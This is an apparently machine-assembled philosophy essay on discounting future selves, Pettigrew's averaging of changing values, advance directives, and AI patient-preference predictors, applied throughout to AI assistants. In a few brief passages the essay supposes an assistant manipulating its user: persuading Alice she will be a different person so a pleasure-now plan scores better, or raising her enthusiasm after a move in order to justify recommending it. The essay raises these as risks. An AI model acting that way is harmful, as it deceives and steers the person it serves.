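Treating suffering differently would change what an AI does in everyday decisions. In each row below, the user has to give up 5 now for something worth 12 later:

| Decision | Relation to the later self | Present interests only | Suffering at full weight | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 30, save for holidays at 70 | 0.3 | 3.6, so spend | 3.6, so spend | 12, so save |
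| At 30, do exercises that prevent pain at 70 | 0.3 | 3.6, so skip them | 12, so do them | 12, so do them |
| At 7, study for a better adult life | 0.2 | 2.4, so play | 2.4, so play | 12, so study |

An AI tutor that let a seven-year-old skip school because she wasn't yet closely connected to her adult self would be a bad tutor. Giving suffering full weight doesn't help her, because skipping school would mostly deprive her of benefits rather than make her suffer. It also makes the AI's decisions depend heavily on whether a loss counts as suffering. The AI would save enough to spare Alice a cold house at 70, but might not protect her hearing, since deafness can deprive someone of a great deal without making them suffer.

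McMahan's distinction between dependent and independent interests gives a better test of when discounting becomes neglect. An interest is independent of a choice if it will exist whatever we choose. Alice at 70 will almost certainly want money, mobility and good hearing whether or not she prepares for them at 30, and McMahan thinks such interests constrain what we may do now. An AI that ignored them would neglect someone who will exist anyway and can't yet object. The schoolgirl's later interest in being able to read is also independent, but her interest in being a good violinist may depend on whether anyone gives her a violin. McMahan thinks there is less reason to create and satisfy an interest like that, unless she already has a stake in developing it.

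The account can also have the surprising implication that preventing blindness in a newborn takes priority over preventing a newborn's death. Millum imagines a hospital with a limited supply of a drug for newborns. Without it, some will die and others will live but go blind. Suppose a healthy life lasts 80 years, a year of blindness counts as half a healthy year, and we multiply a newborn's loss from death by 0.25. Preventing one case of blindness then saves the equivalent of 40 healthy years, while preventing one death saves 20.

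Death is still a greater loss than blindness for a single child who faces one or the other. Millum discounts both losses in that case, which gives 20 for death and 10 for blindness. But when the choice is between two children, the one who will live anyway has later interests that count in full. Millum welcomes the result, though he adds that the dying child may have a stronger claim because they are worse off. A hospital AI that used only these numbers would let that child die, which many parents and doctors would find hard to accept.

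### How connected people feel to their future selves

All the relation strengths so far have been invented. Psychologists have measured something similar by asking people how connected they feel to their future selves. In *Don't Stop Thinking About Tomorrow*, Hal Hershfield and colleagues (2009) showed people seven pairs of circles, ranging from no overlap to almost complete overlap, and asked which pair best matched their relation to the person they would be in ten years. People who chose more overlap discounted future rewards less in a laboratory task. They had also built up more financial assets, even after the researchers controlled for age and education.

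Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tested whether expecting one's identity to change affects choices. They gave students about to graduate a short text that described this time of life as one in which a person's identity either changes greatly or stays stable. Students who read about change were less willing to wait for a larger reward.

Hershfield and colleagues (2011) later used virtual reality to show participants either their present face or a digitally aged version of it. Participants then divided an imaginary $1,000 among several uses. Those who had seen the aged face put an average of $172 into retirement savings, compared with $80 for the others.

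These studies suggest that people care less about future selves who seem remote, which is roughly what they have reason to do on McMahan's account. But people's ratings of their connection to those selves would make poor weights. Seeing an aged version of their own face for a few minutes more than doubled the amount people saved, though it can hardly have doubled the memories, intentions and traits they will share with themselves at 70. The scale is also arbitrary, so a rating of 40 out of 100 doesn't mean that a future benefit of 12 is worth 4.8 to the person now.

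An assistant could also change the ratings. If it used them as weights, it could make a plan for instant pleasure score better by persuading Alice that she will be a different person at 70. It would be safer to treat a low rating as a warning sign. If Alice feels little connection to her older self, the assistant could ask whether she has thought about what she will need at that age.

### Connectedness as shared information

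Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a measure that doesn't rely on feelings. He devised it mainly to work out what an AI has reason to care about when developers can copy, update or delete it, and then extended it to people. An agent with identity pattern u should maximise

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is the well-being of individual i and c(i) is how much of the pattern i carries. The pattern includes someone's memories, values, relationships and traits. If c is 1 for yourself and 0 for everyone else, the formula describes an egoist. If it is 1 for everyone, it describes a utilitarian.

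Hendrycks measures c by the information that two individuals share, with a penalty for information that many others also have. In the simplest version, everyone who carries a piece of information gets an equal share of the credit for it. Suppose Alice's pattern has 10 units. She alone carries 6, she shares 2 with her husband, and the couple shares the last 2 with 998 other people. Alice's connectedness is (6 + 1 + 0.002) ÷ 10, or about 0.70, and her husband's is about 0.10.

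For a whole life, the formula sums connected well-being over future time. Hendrycks argues that this produces a discount without anyone choosing a rate, because information degrades along a chain of causes. The theorem he cites shows that such a chain can't add information about its starting point. It doesn't show how fast Alice's pattern will fade, or that her welfare should matter less as it fades.

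Hendrycks uses this weakening of interests to distinguish growth from self-betrayal. Someone may reasonably accept weaker links to their future self in return for a large gain in well-being, but if they abandon their deepest values for money, the rewards go to someone who is no longer quite them. That seems right about selling out, but Steuwer's objection to discounting by connectedness applies here too, since the formula would also discount the rewards of giving up cruel values.

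Hendrycks and McMahan disagree most about bodies:

| Who exists later | McMahan | Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at 70, with many memories lost | Weaker interest | Lower weight |
| Alice's conscious brain, with all memories and character erased | Some interest, at least in avoiding imminent torture | Little weight, if only psychological information counts |
| An exact replica, after Alice's body is destroyed | No self-interested concern | High weight |

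Hendrycks's view suits software, which can move between computers without losing anything that seems to matter. McMahan's is more plausible about the person left after doctors erase Alice's mind, since it would be bad to conclude that her pain hardly counts as Alice's. An assistant serving a living person won't encounter replicas, so for now whether the brain is the same matters most in cases of severe memory loss.

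In ordinary cases, a bigger difference is that Hendrycks's weights extend to other people, while McMahan's relations hold only within one life, except in imaginary cases such as division. Hendrycks gives illustrative weights of 0.577 to the self, 0.093 to a spouse and 0.020 to a best friend, based partly on guesses about shared time and fading memories. An AI that used these weights to serve Alice's interests would give up a benefit of 10 for her, worth 5.77, to secure a benefit of 100 for her husband, worth 9.3. Alice might approve, but she might also have wanted an assistant that let her decide whether to make such sacrifices.

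More strangely, the penalty for shared information can make Alice's well-being count for much less even though she has lost nothing. If she told her husband everything that only she had known, each of them would get half of those 6 units, and both would score about 0.40. A sentient assistant that remembered her whole life would also get a share.

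## Averaging the values of past, present and future selves

Discounting by connectedness settles how much a future benefit matters to Alice now, but she still needs a way to measure the benefit, and her earlier and later values may disagree about its size. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which values people should use when they expect their values to change. He struggled for more than ten years over whether to adopt a child. Given his values at the time, he would have disliked having less time for his friends, but he had watched other people become parents and come to value time with their children more. If he adopted, his values might well change too, so that he would be glad he had done it.

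The standard theory of rational choice gives each possible outcome a utility, a number measuring how much the person values it. It multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. This assumes a single set of utilities, and Pettigrew first considers whether we can keep that assumption.

### Attempts to keep a single set of values

One could deny that people's basic values ever change. Suppose you like lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. On Monday, a friend offers to bring you one of them on Friday. You should ask for chocolate, because you value the pleasure on both days. Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream, but for larger changes the constant value would have to be something like getting whatever you want at the time. He imagines Aneri, who can take a conservation job that suits her fairly well or join the police. Police work would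 gradually make her more conformist, until it suited her slightly better than conservation suits her now. On this view, she has to join the police, however much her values would change.

The view also goes wrong about long projects. Chinara wants to have written a novel, sees little value in a half-written one, and expects to stop caring about the achievement once she finishes. She would never have a finished novel at a time when she valued having one, so the view implies that she shouldn't start. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational to start.

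Another approach is to look at what people want to want. Giang values only seriousness but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, so he has a reason to spend time with a more frivolous friend. But these wishes can change too. Someone who doesn't want children, and is content not to want them, may become a parent who wants them and is equally content with that. Wishes about those wishes can also change, so appealing to them doesn't solve the problem. Pettigrew adds that when what we want conflicts with what we want to want, we could revise either. A person who watches reality television and wishes they preferred Handel might reasonably drop the wish.

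In a review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) finds these objections serious but suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages the book gives them. That seems fair, since the argument about Handel shows that higher-order wishes don't always take priority, but they might still deserve extra weight.

The last approach treats values as beliefs about what is objectively valuable. On this view, Alice should treat her future enthusiasm for living abroad as evidence, adjust her beliefs as far as it warrants, and act on them. Pettigrew thinks this would solve the problem if values were such beliefs. But it requires a single correct answer to exactly how much better a life among books is than a life among nature, or doing physics than playing in a band. He accepts that the end of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but doubts that there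 are such facts about everything people care about.

### The weighted average

Pettigrew proposes instead that we treat a person as a group whose members are their selves at different times, and combine the members' values. He doesn't combine their beliefs. If you decide for a group using your own best estimate of the facts, after hearing everyone else's, the others may think you are mistaken but can't complain of unfairness. If you use only your own values, they can. So his formula, which he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution, uses the present self's probabilities and everybody's utilities:

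Score of an option = Σ P(s) × [a₁U₁(s) + a₂U₂(s) + … + aₙUₙ(s)]

Here each s is a possible outcome of the option, and P(s) is the probability the person now assigns to it. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the person's selves at different times, and the weights a₁ to aₙ are all at least 0 and sum to 1.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post about the book of the same name, gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to emigrate to join her sister's family. She used to be devoted to her home town and still slightly prefers to stay. She expects to care much more about family as she gets older, whatever she decides.

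| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self | Score with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Score with weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Emigrating | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from her past self to her future self reverses the decision, although her present self has half the weight both times. These figures treat the outcomes as certain. Suppose Alice thinks she has a one in five chance of being lonely abroad, in which case her future self would score emigrating at 1. With the second set of weights, emigrating scores 0.8 × 5.8 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 5.16, which is still higher than 4.6.

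The result changes if moving would cause Alice's new values. In Pettigrew's formula, only the selves who exist in an outcome score that outcome. If Alice would keep her present values by staying, her future self would score staying at 6, not 2. Staying then gets 6.4 with the first weights and 6.2 with the second, while emigrating gets 5.1 and 5.8, so she should stay with either set. The first table does not fit this case, because it scores staying partly by the values of a future self who would exist only if Alice emigrated.

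In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between a conservation job and joining the police. Conservation scores 5 with both her present self and the future self who takes that job. Police work scores 3 with her present self and 10 with the future police officer. On a weighted average that leaves out her past selves, she should join the police if her present self has less than five-sevenths of the weight, and take the conservation job if it has more.

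### Why he averages scores and not rankings

Two of Alice's three selves in the table rank staying first, so a majority vote would keep her at home even if her future self would be miserable there. Rankings leave out how strongly each self cares. Pettigrew illustrates this with two groups of three voters:

| Group | Scores for option A | Scores for option B | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
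| First | 10, 4, 7 | 1, 5, 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Second | 5, 1, 6 | 4, 10, 4 | 4 | 6 |

In both groups the first and third voters prefer A and the second prefers B, so any rule that uses only rankings must choose the same option for both. However, A has the higher average in the first group and B has the higher average in the second. The Borda count partly makes up for the lack of information about how strongly voters prefer an option, because an option ranked several places above another is often one the voter likes much more. But someone might like five careers almost equally and still have to rank them, so a large gap in rank can reflect a small difference in preference.

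A theorem by Kenneth Arrow also shows that no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one member complete control, and rank any two options solely by how the members rank those two. Pettigrew doesn't rely on the theorem, because he finds the last requirement implausible. His main objection to using rankings is that we shouldn't ignore the strengths of people's preferences if we know them.

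Pettigrew applies the same reasoning to how people arrive at their scores. Maura and Noni can see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama, or stay at home, which both score at 0. Maura would score a biopic at 3 and a drama at −5, and is 75 per cent sure it is a biopic. Noni's scores and probabilities are the other way round. Each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, so if we average their expected scores, they should go. But if we first average their scores for each kind of film, both kinds get −1, so they should stay at home. Pettigrew prefers this second method because Maura and Noni agree only by accident, as a result of making different guesses about the film.

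The method's answer can change with how we describe the outcome. If we describe it only as "seeing *Washington*", both score it at 1, so if we average those utilities, they should go out after all. Pettigrew shows that the same instability can affect one person whose values will shift as they learn more. He therefore requires a description that includes everything any of the person's selves will ever care about. This makes the answer stable, but few people could describe their next ten years that fully.

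Pettigrew also defends averaging over other kinds of compromise. Suppose three friends score the cinema and darts at (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3). A compromise of (6, 1) is worse than (6, 4), which is closer to all three friends' scores. Pettigrew proves that for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some alternative is closer to everyone's scores. The proof doesn't establish which weights to use.

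### Comparing the scores of different selves

Averaging requires all the selves' utilities to be on one scale. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we halve both of Alice's future scores in the first table, to 1 and 4.5, they express the same preferences, but the second set of weights now favors staying, by 4.2 to 4.0.

We can measure a single self's utilities by offering it gambles. The worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 10. If Alice is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome scores 7.5. In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) argues that this method fails for some life-changing choices because the risk is part of what people value in them. Mountaineering without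 danger would be a different activity, and a teacher may be proud of having stayed committed in a job that makes many colleagues cynical. Pettigrew admits that the method sometimes gives wrong results, as thermometers do, but Randell argues that it may fail for the very decisions Pettigrew's theory is meant to handle. This is a problem with one way of measuring utilities, though, and Pettigrew could still average them if he found a better one.

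Putting different selves on the same scale is harder. Pettigrew rejects several methods:

- We could give every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. But then someone who dreams up ever more horrible tortures raises the score of a lemon ice cream just by imagining them.
- We could ask Alice to imagine being each of her selves and compare their situations from the inside. People may be unable to do this for the changes that matter most, such as becoming a parent.
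- We could look for outcomes that both selves value equally, such as eating chocolate ice cream. But once Aneri is a police officer, eating ice cream means eating it as a police officer, and she values that whole situation more than she used to.

His own method compares differences in value. Suppose present Alice scores staying at 6 and emigrating at 4, and judges that her value for emigrating will rise by as much as the gap between the two. Her future self then scores emigrating at 4 + 2 = 6. A second such judgement, about an outcome her future self values differently from emigrating, fixes the rest of the future self's scale.

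Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, since they never have to state the absolute strength of a desire. It is easier than the alternatives, but Alice has to make the judgement before she changes, so she is predicting a comparison that only her later self could check. Settling the size of a unit also isn't enough if staying and emigrating lead to different future selves, because adding 100 to all the emigrant's scores could then decide which option scores higher. Adding 100 to all of one self's scores makes no difference if the same selves score both options.

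### Whether past preferences count

Alice's past self determines the result under the first set of weights in the table. If it had no weight, and the other two weights kept their ratio and rose to 0.625 and 0.375, emigrating would win by 5.9 to 4.5.

Many philosophers think past preferences should count for nothing. Pettigrew quotes Parfit, who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young and asked whether this gave him any reason to write poems after he had lost the desire. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. His view would be easier to accept if Parfit had wanted to be a poet only for as long as the desire lasted, but Parfit says his desire didn't depend on that condition.

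Parfit and James Griffin offered a case for counting past preferences. Bill has been an atheist all his life and prided himself on facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If only his present and future values count, he should call one, and many people find that hard to accept. Pettigrew doesn't think the case proves much, because Bill's values may not have changed. Fear may be tempting him to act against them, as a box of chocolates tempts someone who still cares more about their health. Pettigrew compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after being moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* and has a fatal accident on the way home. Few people would object to her calling a priest.

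Pettigrew's own argument appeals to gratitude. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and studied hard at school so that she could support herself. She has now lost interest in music and wants to study physics, and her schoolwork has earned her a place at university. He thinks she owes her past selves something, as she might owe a grandmother who had given up her own interests to educate her. On his principle, a self who has justly benefited from the sacrifices of past selves must give their preferences some weight, and more weight the greater the sacrifice.

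One of Pettigrew's qualifications weakens this argument. To stop people from creating obligations by doing unwanted favours, he says that a burden counts as a sacrifice only if the person who bears it isn't aiming at something that would make up for it. A grandmother who pays for a child's education so that the child will go to university has made an investment, so the child owes her nothing. But most people who prepare for a career do so because they intend to have it. If Blandine practised to become a musician, she was investing too. Pettigrew avoids this by supposing that she wanted only to put her later self in a good position to choose, which is an unusual reason to practise. The argument shows that past selves can have a claim, but probably not that they often do.

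### Whether nearer selves count for more

Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable, though not compulsory, to give more weight to selves with closer psychological links to the present one. He objects to weighting every self equally at all times because people would then feel alienated from their own decisions. Alice would have to act on values averaged over her whole life, and she might recognise few of them as hers.

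Favouring the present self creates a problem because which self is present changes over time. Arif Ahmed argues that people who give less weight to selves they are less connected to can be exploited. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning and a ticket for *In the Heights* in the afternoon. They will pay a little for the *Hamilton* ticket and later pay again to switch, though they could have had the *In the Heights* ticket for free. Pettigrew's own theory permits the same pattern, since a self who had little weight when Aneri joined the police will have a lot once she has served for ten years.

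Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational. He mentions the natural reply that people have no particular reason to expect such a series of offers. That reply is fair for someone choosing a musical, but less reassuring for software that handles a person's money for years, because sellers could learn when its weights shift and time their offers to match.

### Selves one disapproves of

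One objection to averaging is that it requires Alice to give weight to selves whose values she dislikes. Randell describes a new teacher who may come to care more about fitting in with jaded colleagues than about teaching well. It seems odd to let that possible future self influence the decision to take the job.

Pettigrew could reply that the duty to consider other selves doesn't depend on approving of them. He imagines a group of captives who take turns making decisions, with only one able to decide at a time. Whoever is deciding should take the others' preferences into account, even preferences they don't share. In the post for Open for Debate, he similarly describes the present self as able to decide for the whole person now but soon having to step down. He also points out that if only present values counted, people could never move away from them unless those values recommended it. His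 theory also allows the present self to give itself extra weight.

This argument is persuasive about selves who are merely different, but less so about selves who are worse, since a captive could surely ignore another captive who wanted to hurt people. Pettigrew partly allows for this by saying that we benefit people by satisfying their *permissible* values. But a cynical teacher's values are probably permissible, so the present self would have to give them a low weight instead of excluding them.

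Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that closeness to the present need not settle how much weight each self gets. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If closer selves count for more, he should sign. But then Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires, should commit her money to portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better.

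Pettigrew's theory can accommodate that, along with almost any other reason for choosing weights, because its only rational constraint on the weights is that they sum to 1. Burri concludes that the theory is of limited practical use, but still calls the book exceptionally rich and recommends it, doubting that any work in decision theory could do much better.

### When an assistant does the averaging

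Pettigrew is writing for people who decide for themselves. If an AI assistant does the averaging for Alice, some of his arguments no longer apply directly. The argument from alienation gives Alice a reason to favour her present values, but the assistant isn't one of her selves and is no closer to her present self than to the others. It would need a different reason to favour present Alice, such as her right to run her own life. The argument from gratitude doesn't apply directly either, since Alice benefited from her past selves' sacrifices and the assistant didn't. Pettigrew allows that other people have no right to enforce some obligations of this kind. So the assistant might remind Alice what she once gave up to stay in her home town, but it would need further justification for holding her to that obligation.

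The probabilities also no longer come only from Alice. The assistant may know how thousands of emigrants felt after five years, and may predict better than Alice how she will feel. But her choices alone can't put her selves on a common scale. To do that, the assistant would have to ask her to compare the expected change with differences she already understands.

The assistant can also influence which future self comes to exist. In the version of the example where moving would change Alice's values, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, emigrating scores 2.4 plus 0.3 times the emigrant's own score for it. Staying scores 6.4, so the emigrant would have to score emigrating above 13.3 for it to win, which is impossible on a ten-point scale, however enthusiastic she became. But if her present self scored both options at 5, staying would get 5.6, and emigrating would win once the emigrant's score rose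 above 9. An assistant that could make her a little more enthusiastic after the move could then use that enthusiasm to justify recommending it.

If a designer sets the weights, the designer may in effect decide whether Alice emigrates. If Alice sets them, her present self controls how much the others count, and she can adjust them until she gets the answer she wants. The assistant could instead tell her which weights would change the decision. In the original example, if her present self keeps half the weight, emigrating wins once her future self has more than about 31 per cent. Alice can then consider whether her older self deserves that much weight without choosing an exact number.

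## Promises and instructions that a later self rejects

While Alice is deciding, she can give her future self as little weight as she likes. But her future self will eventually make the decisions, so people who distrust the values they may come to hold sometimes ask someone else to refuse their later instructions.

Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has become cynical, and he asks her to revoke the document and says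 he releases her from her promise.

She might refuse because she thinks that losing his ideals shows he can no longer judge soundly, or because she thinks his judgement is fine but he isn't the man she made the promise to, so he can't cancel it. Parfit asks us to suppose that the husband's judgement is sound. Most of us believe that anyone of sound mind can release us from a promise we made to them, whatever it was about. The wife can then refuse only if she thinks she owes the promise to someone else, the young man she married. Parfit compares this to having promised someone who has since died that you would help his children, since nobody can now release you from that promise.

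One difficulty is that the young man doesn't own the land yet. If he and the middle-aged man are as distinct as two people, he gave away somebody else's inheritance and his wife promised to help. She could answer that the peasants deserve the land whoever inherits it, but then the promise adds little to the argument. If the two men are one person, the young man was giving away his own future property, but he can also change his mind about it.

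### Smokers, Odysseus and patients who expect to relapse

Suppose a smoker makes you promise never to give her cigarettes, even if she begs for them. When she begs, she is plainly still the person you made the promise to. Parfit thinks you may still refuse, because addiction clouds her judgement. He says the same about extreme pain or stress, and about extraordinary temptation, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them.

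Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, is more willing to let people give in to temptation. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions, who instructs doctors in writing to refuse him one even if he asks. When he is about to die without one, he pleads for it. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow, because giving in to temptation is still a way of running one's own life. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also left him temporarily deranged, Dworkin thinks giving him blood would violate his autonomy, because he lacks the capacity to revoke his earlier decision.

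By Dworkin's test, the begging smoker has probably released you, since a craving doesn't destroy someone's general ability to live by her own values. Whether Odysseus has released his crew depends on what we imagine the song does to him. Our reactions may also depend on what refusing involves. Doctors who withhold blood let a man die, while a friend who keeps the cigarettes only declines to help, and the smoker can still walk to a shop. An AI assistant would need a much stronger justification to block the user's card than to decline to order cigarettes.

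In a self-binding psychiatric directive, a person who is well but expects another episode of mental illness asks doctors to treat them during it even if they refuse. If the episode takes away their capacity to decide, they are in the same position as the deranged Witness, and their clouded judgement is a good reason to follow the directive. The idea that a promise is owed to a different self is a poor reason, because the patient who recovers will have close links to the patient who signed, and it would be strange to say that somebody else existed during, say, three weeks of illness in between.

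The directive is harder to defend if it tells doctors to step in at the first warning signs, while the patient can still think clearly. On Dworkin's test, a refusal at that point counts as a change of mind, so the doctors have to accept it even if acting early would do the most good.

### Margo

People with dementia may never regain the capacity they had when they gave their instructions. The medical student Andrew Firlik described Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, as remarkably happy. Dworkin later asked what doctors should do if such a woman had signed a refusal of life-saving treatment before her illness and now had pneumonia, which is easy to cure but would kill her without treatment.

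Dworkin thinks the doctors should let Margo die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that he distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in enjoying things, and they expire when a person no longer enjoys those things. There is no point in giving a woman dolls because she loved them as a child. Critical interests are interests in having what one cares about come true, whether or not one experiences it. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. If Margo cared about not ending her life in dementia, she still has that interest, although she no longer understands it.

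Dworkin also argues from autonomy. In the 1986 paper, he says that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values, and that this includes deciding what happens once they can no longer decide. Both arguments treat the whole person as the unit. Dworkin believes that a person survives even the most serious dementia, and admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if this were false. Steuwer's example of a patient who dreads being tortured after Alzheimer's sets in gives him some support.

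Dworkin calls the consequences of his view austere. Doctors would have to let a patient die because of a document she signed years before, even if she were now pleading to live. He accepts that we may be unable to do this, or may have other good reasons not to, but says we would then be violating the patient's autonomy. He also grants that people are poor judges of what would be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced. That seems a more serious problem than he allows. A critical interest isn't supposed to depend on how dementia feels, but people often dread dementia partly because of how they expect it to feel, and Margo's happiness suggests they can be wrong.

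Rebecca Dresser focuses on the patient as they are now. A decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so she sees no use in serving interests the patient no longer has. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes her as calling it "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severely reduced mental abilities. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that respecting people's autonomy means honouring only the desires they have now.

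In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but argues that some patients with dementia can still form critical interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what Dworkin calls the capacity for autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's can destroy the second ability and leave the first. A woman who didn't want to live with the disease because she prized her independence may no longer care about independence but still care about her family. If she is too confused to organise her life around her family, someone else can do that for her. Jaworska therefore also takes the present stage as the unit, provided that it can still value things.

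Whether this protects Margo depends on whether she values anything or only enjoys herself. Her cheerfulness doesn't show which, so an AI that measured only her mood couldn't tell, though relatives who visit every week might be able to.

Jaworska has argued that even when patients can no longer value anything, their survival can matter more than their earlier wishes about the shape of their lives, since a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a life that went well. McMahan sides with the earlier self, who was rational and lived through most of the life, but he also assumes that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in living on.

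### Software that predicts what a patient would choose

Most people never write a directive. When they lose capacity, relatives or other surrogates usually have to guess what they would have wanted, and when the medically best treatment is unclear, those guesses are only slightly better than chance. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) cites this result and proposes training an existing language model further on text by or about one patient, so that doctors and relatives could ask it what that patient would choose. An earlier proposal would have predicted a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background.

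They list several kinds of data, which come from different parts of a life:

| Data | When it dates from | Whose preferences it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, blog posts, social media | Any time in the patient's adult life | Many stages, and mostly those that wrote the most |
| Treatment decisions in health records | Whenever the patient needed care | The stages that were ill |
| Questionnaires and tests that make people choose between options | The day the patient answers | One competent stage, imagining illness |
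| Answers from relatives | Usually after the patient loses capacity | The patient as relatives remember them |
| Surveys of the population | The date of the survey | Other people |

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that the aim is to find out what patients wanted when they were last autonomous. But a model trained on a lifetime of messages may instead report what an earlier self wanted. Suppose Alice loses capacity at 70. In her thirties she wrote 900 messages suggesting she would want every possible treatment, and in her sixties she wrote 100 suggesting she would prefer comfort. If the model is trained on each message once, nine-tenths of its evidence comes from her thirties.

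The 2024 proposal would let people exclude old material, such as posts from more than a decade ago that no longer reflect them. Developers could also show the model some data more often during training. Each message from Alice's sixties would have to appear nine times to match her earlier messages in number. Choosing how often to repeat them means choosing how much weight to give her earlier and later selves.

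Earp and colleagues point out that the software could learn from text only weeks old, while a directive may be many years old. That is an advantage if the patient was healthy until a sudden accident. If the patient has dementia, her newest messages may come from after her judgement began to fail, so someone has to decide when she was last competent before the software can predict her preferences at that stage.

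In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that this kind of training strips away dates and context, so the model can't distinguish what a patient said last month from what she said twenty years ago, or a joke from a serious statement. Developers could add the date to each message before training, but it would still be hard to tell which messages had produced a given answer. Marchegiani's main argument is a dilemma. If the patient's writing contains evidence of what she wanted, her family would do better to read it. If it doesn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns learned from other people, and its answers will seem to reflect her views.

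Marchegiani suggests software that finds the relevant statements and shows them word for word with their dates. Weighing hundreds of small hints would be harder for a family than the dilemma implies, but the software has one clear advantage for patients whose values changed. If Alice asked for every possible treatment at 35 and for comfort care at 65, her family would see both statements and could decide whether to follow the younger or the older Alice.

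The evidence so far is limited. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the study covers one decision and compares predictions with survey answers, not with what people would have wanted after years of illness.

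Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy, which is close to the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani replies that this model was given the interviews directly, whereas the model Earp and colleagues propose would have to learn from years of text through training. Two weeks is also too short for most people's values to change much.

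Nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because she can't answer, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with what people say shortly before they lose capacity, which would at least test the predictions against the right person-stage. They hadn't finished a full prototype when they wrote the 2026 paper. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project is developing a version that questions people about realistic scenarios and doesn't treat their preferences as fixed.

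Even a perfect prediction of what a patient would have decided wouldn't settle what to do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the prediction from the moral claim that others should act on it. Dworkin gives special authority only to decisions people actually made about the circumstances they are now in. In his view, a guess about what Margo would have chosen can help show what is good for her, but it isn't an exercise of her autonomy. Dresser would say that a prediction of what Margo once wanted answers the wrong question. Earp and colleagues partly agree, since they say doctors should also ask incapacitated patients what they want now, and that the answers may matter in their own right.

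### What an assistant should do with "never let me"

Suppose a user tells an assistant never to let her do something, whatever she says later, and then asks to do it. What the assistant should do depends on who it thinks can cancel the instruction.

Under a whole-person rule, both requests come from one person, who can revoke the instruction whenever she is thinking clearly. The instruction still protects her from decisions driven by cravings, panic or illness. So "never" means "not while my judgement is clouded", and the assistant has to be able to recognise when that is the case.

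A present-stage rule treats the instruction only as evidence of what she wants now. The assistant follows it if she is asleep or hasn't said anything different, but a direct request normally overrides it. The begging smoker complicates this, because she may want a cigarette and still want help resisting it. Both are present desires, so the assistant would have to find out which matters more to her.

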